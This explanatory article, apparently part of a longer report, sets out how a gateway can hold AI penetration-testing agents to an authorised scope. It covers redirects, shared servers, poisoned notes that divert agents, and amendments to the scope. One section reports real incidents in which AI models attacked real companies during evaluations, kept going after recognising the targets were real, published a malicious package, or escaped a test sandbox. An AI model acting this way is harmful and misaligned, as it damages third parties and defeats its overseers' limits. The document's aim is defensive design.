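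GPT-5.1 Codex Mini kept both systems running, but its requests to the website returned 21,619 personal records, counting repeats. A limit on requests per second might not have prevented that, because one request can return many records. A firm could also limit how much customer data the agent may retrieve. Ho ran each combination only once, so the figures are weak evidence of which model is safer.

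The file can also contain stop conditions. The gateway could run a check like Ho's and block all requests once the client's site stops responding, without waiting for the agent to detect the outage.

NeuroSploit, an open-source penetration-testing agent, has a similar design. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (dos Santos, 2026) explains that the software around the model holds a signed token with the permitted hosts, address ranges and web paths, an upper limit on the kinds of action, a period of validity and the operator's identity. The software checks every action against the token before allowing it. The scope can narrow during a run but never widen. The paper measures how the agent grades findings and how long it takes, but not how well this check works.

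### One connection request

Suppose the agent wants to open the web shop's login page at 9:15 p.m. on 14 October. It asks the gateway to make the connection, and the gateway takes these steps:

1. It loads the engagement file from its own storage and verifies the signatures, the version number and the expiry date. If any of these is wrong, it refuses every connection.
2. It looks up the shop's name itself and gets 203.0.113.10. It doesn't rely on an address from the agent, which might have come from a poisoned note.
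3. It confirms that the name and the address are both among the targets and that the page isn't excluded. An exclusion overrides a target.
4. It compares the action with the permitted techniques. Opening a login page is part of an ordinary web test.
5. It checks the time and the rate. The request falls within the window, and the agent has sent only four other requests in the past second.
6. It allows the request and connects to the exact address that it checked. If it looked up the name again, it might get a different address.
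7. It adds the request, the address, the file's version and the decision to a tamper-evident log.

Now suppose the shop replies with a redirect to a payment company's login page at 198.51.100.20. Many web tools follow redirects automatically, so the first address could pass the check while the tool connects to an address that was never checked. The gateway has to treat the redirect as a new request and start again at step 1. This time it refuses at step 3 and logs the refusal. The agent can mention the payment company in its report but can't test the login page.

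The rate limit has to cover all the agents in an engagement together. If four agents each kept to 10 requests per second, the shop would receive 40.

The agent's permitted actions are easier to list than its forbidden ones. Caldwell and colleagues point out that a program that detects violations would need to list every forbidden host, alias, redirect, account and operation. The gateway avoids much of this work because it refuses any destination that isn't in the file.

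Limits on techniques are harder to enforce than limits on addresses. Websites normally encrypt their traffic, so to see which technique is being used, the gateway has to decrypt the traffic or run the testing tools itself. Even then, a request that reassigns a helpdesk ticket may look like any other request to the same server, so the gateway needs a specific rule to block it. A person or a separate model can also review proposed actions before they run, and may catch some violations that fixed rules miss.

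This is a serious limitation because only two of ScopeBench's 30 tasks are classed as moves to a different host. Others involve another customer's data, a more powerful account or a forbidden change on a permitted system. An address check alone would probably have stopped only a minority of the violations.

The gateway can also miss connections that a permitted server makes for the agent. Some web applications fetch a page from an address that the user supplies. The gateway can check the agent's connection to the application, which is in scope, but not the application's own connection to the other address. To control that connection, the client would have to restrict what its server can reach during the test.

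### Diversion between permitted hosts

The gateway can stop a false report from sending the agent to another company's server, but it can't stop the report from diverting the agent from host A to host B. The client has authorised tests of both hosts, so the gateway allows every request to B. If the test runs out of time before the agent gets to A, the log will contain no violations, but the client won't learn about the flaw on A.

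| Effect of the false information | Result of the connection check |
|---|---|
| The agent moves to another company's server | The gateway refuses the connection |
| The agent tests host B before host A | The gateway allows it |
| The agent skips a host that it wrongly believes someone has tested | The gateway has no request to check |
| The agent uses a forbidden technique on host A | The gateway refuses only if it recognises the technique |
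| The agent reports a flaw that doesn't exist | The gateway doesn't check the report |

Before sending the report, the firm can still find skipped hosts by comparing the engagement file's list of targets with the log of allowed connections. If the report lists a host as tested but the log contains no connection to it, the report or the log is wrong. This comparison won't reveal a host that the agent contacted once and then abandoned because of a false reply.

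The file could also reserve time for each target, such as 30 minutes each for hosts A and B in a two-hour test. A false report could then take up to an hour and a half of testing away from A, but the agent would still spend at least 30 minutes on it. The disadvantage is that the agent would have to spend half an hour on B even when it had good reason to spend the whole test on A.

### Shared servers and changing addresses

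One web server often hosts sites for many companies at the same address. If the engagement file lists only the address, the gateway will also let the agent test the other companies' sites. The gateway therefore also has to check the site's name in each request. Some tests, such as a scan of all the services on the machine, aren't aimed at any one site and can affect every company hosted there. The firm should leave these tests out unless the hosting company has agreed to them. A heavy test of the client's own site could also slow down the other sites, so a shared server may need a lower rate limit.

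A cloud provider can reassign an IP address during an engagement. If the client shuts down its stock server on Tuesday and the provider gives the server's address, 203.0.113.11, to another customer on Wednesday, a gateway that checks only the address will let the agent attack that customer. Checking only the hostname is also unsafe, because anyone who can edit its DNS records can point it at a machine the client doesn't own.

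Requiring both the name and the address to match the file is safer, but it will sometimes block legitimate tests because large websites often use content delivery networks whose addresses change frequently. The file can list the network's whole address range, as long as the gateway still checks the site's name. The client owns the site but not the machines that deliver it, so the firm may also need permission from the network's operator.

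Ownership can be unclear even when nothing changes. A client might use a supplier's login service, or still run a server for a business it sold last year. The gateway can't determine who owns these systems, so it should refuse connections to them until someone with authority adds them to the file.

### What AWS and Rapid7 say they enforce

AWS and Rapid7 both describe limits outside the model's instructions, but neither company's description includes test results.

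AWS sells a penetration-testing agent called AWS Security Agent. According to its documentation, customers must prove they own a target before a test can start, either by adding a record to the site's domain settings or by making the site return a particular string. The network then blocks requests to any URL except the target and a list of other URLs the agent may access. Customers can also exclude URLs and choose which kinds of vulnerability to test for.

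The documentation says internal controls limit the number of calls to a target. But customers can't schedule a test or set their own limit on simultaneous requests, so the time-window and rate fields in the example file would have no direct equivalent. Customers also can't see the agent's plan in advance, because it depends on what the agent finds, but they can follow the logs and stop the test. AWS says it will end all tests running in an account if it detects an attempt to test someone else's system.

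AWS's ownership check proves control of a domain name or website, but it doesn't prove permission to test everything behind it. A small business could pass the check for a site on a shared server that belongs to a hosting company. AWS says customers are responsible for having permission to test every system the test may affect.

Rapid7's *Formalizing Red Teaming Offensive Methodology as a Multi-Agent AI Architecture* (2026) describes a system that the security company's testers use. Rapid7 says the system checks every action against the authorised scope before carrying it out, and reports out-of-scope discoveries without probing them. The system also classifies each test of a running system as non-destructive, destructive or ambiguous. A tester currently approves each of these tests, but Rapid7 wants low-risk, read-only actions to run automatically in future.

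Rapid7 doesn't specify which component checks the scope or whether the model can influence the check. It lists enforcing scope through instructions instead of code among the weaknesses it learned about while building the system, which suggests that its own check is in code. The human approval gives some protection against forbidden techniques that a fixed rule would miss. It would protect less against a diversion from A to B, since a test of B would look reasonable to the person approving it.

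### Real break-ins after mistakes in test settings

Fixed limits are only useful if they are correct. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google each confirmed that an AI model had broken into at least one real organisation during a security test. In all three cases, incorrect test settings gave the models internet access that the developers hadn't intended. All three tests involved Irregular, a company that runs security evaluations for AI developers.

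None of the accounts contains evidence of poisoning, and nobody is known to have planted false information. The models were doing evaluation exercises, not tests for a client.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) is the most detailed account. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The testers' prompt set no limits on where the models could look for the flag. It also told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open.

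In the first incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one online and attacked it. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In every run, the model eventually recognised that the system was real, but this didn't make it stop.

An engagement file would have helped only if it identified the target properly. If it had listed only the fictional company's name, the gateway would have looked up the name on the internet, got the real company's address and allowed the attack. If it had also listed the simulated machine's private address, the gateway would have refused the connection to the real company, and the refusals in the log would have alerted the testers that something was wrong with the simulation.

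In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it in about an hour. The model had no connection to any of those systems when it published the package. A testing firm might well let its agent reach PyPI to install tools, so the file would have to permit downloads and forbid uploads.

In the third, an internal research model couldn't reach its fictional target and scanned about 9,000 other targets. It broke into one company's application, then concluded that the system was real and stopped. Anthropic says that Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope. That may be true, but ScopeBench suggests that a clear explanation often isn't enough when the agent can't complete its task within the limits.

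Meta's account is much shorter. In August, Meta said that one of its models had internet access because of a misconfiguration by Irregular and had exploited a flaw in another company's service, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Financial Express' *How Meta’s AI breached a real-world corporate network* (2026) reports that Irregular also blamed the test setup and said the model hadn't broken out by itself. Meta promised a full explanation but doesn't appear to have published one.

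Google's case dates from May but became public only in September. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google felt the break-ins did not require public disclosure. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Gemini had improper internet access while it worked on a task about a fictional company. Irregular said the same problem had affected other AI developers. The model guessed a password in one case and used login details from public records in the other two. Google said the model mistook the websites for part of the test and stopped before doing further damage in all three cases. A gateway that allowed only the correct targets would have refused the connections, whether or not Gemini stopped on its own.

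A testing firm can look for this kind of mistake before an engagement by trying to connect from the agent's machine to a harmless address that the firm owns and the file doesn't list. If the connection succeeds, the agent has a route around the gateway or the limits are wrong. Anthropic says it would have helped to check every path to the internet beforehand and to monitor the runs as they happened.

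The gateway itself also has to be secure, because correct settings can't rule out a flaw in the software that enforces them. OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, and Anthropic began its review after that disclosure. Anthropic's models had used a connection that was already open, which correct settings would have closed.

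### Changing the limits during an engagement

A test often turns up systems that nobody mentioned when the client and the firm agreed on the scope. Suppose the agent finds that the web shop gets its prices from a server at 203.0.113.40, which isn't in the engagement file. The gateway refuses the connection, and the agent reports what it found. If the client wants the server tested, the firm can propose an amendment:

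1. The lead tester asks the client to confirm who owns the server, using the contact details in the original contract.
2. The firm writes version 2 of the file, which adds the server and gives it its own techniques and rate limit.
3. The client's head of IT and the lead tester both sign it.
4. The gateway verifies that these are the people named in version 1 and that the new version number is higher. It then replaces the old file and records the change.

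The gateway must refuse version 1 from then on. Version 1 still has valid signatures, so someone could otherwise bring back an older file with wider limits.

The agent can supply evidence for an amendment, but it shouldn't be the only source. If the agent wrongly believes that the price server belongs to the client because of a poisoned note, it will repeat the claim in its request, and a busy manager might sign it. Approvers therefore need to see where the claim came from and confirm it separately. They can't rely on contact details that the agent found during the test, because an attacker could have planted those too.

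An amendment that narrows the scope can be simpler. If the price server starts to fail, the client shouldn't have to wait for two signatures before the testing stops, so the file can let either side remove a target or pause the test immediately. Putting the target back would require both signatures. NeuroSploit is stricter and doesn't allow the scope to widen during a run, so its operator would presumably have to start a new run with a new token to widen it.

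The gateway also has to apply the new limits to connections that are already open. Otherwise, an agent that logged in to the price server an hour earlier could keep using that session after the server is removed from the file.
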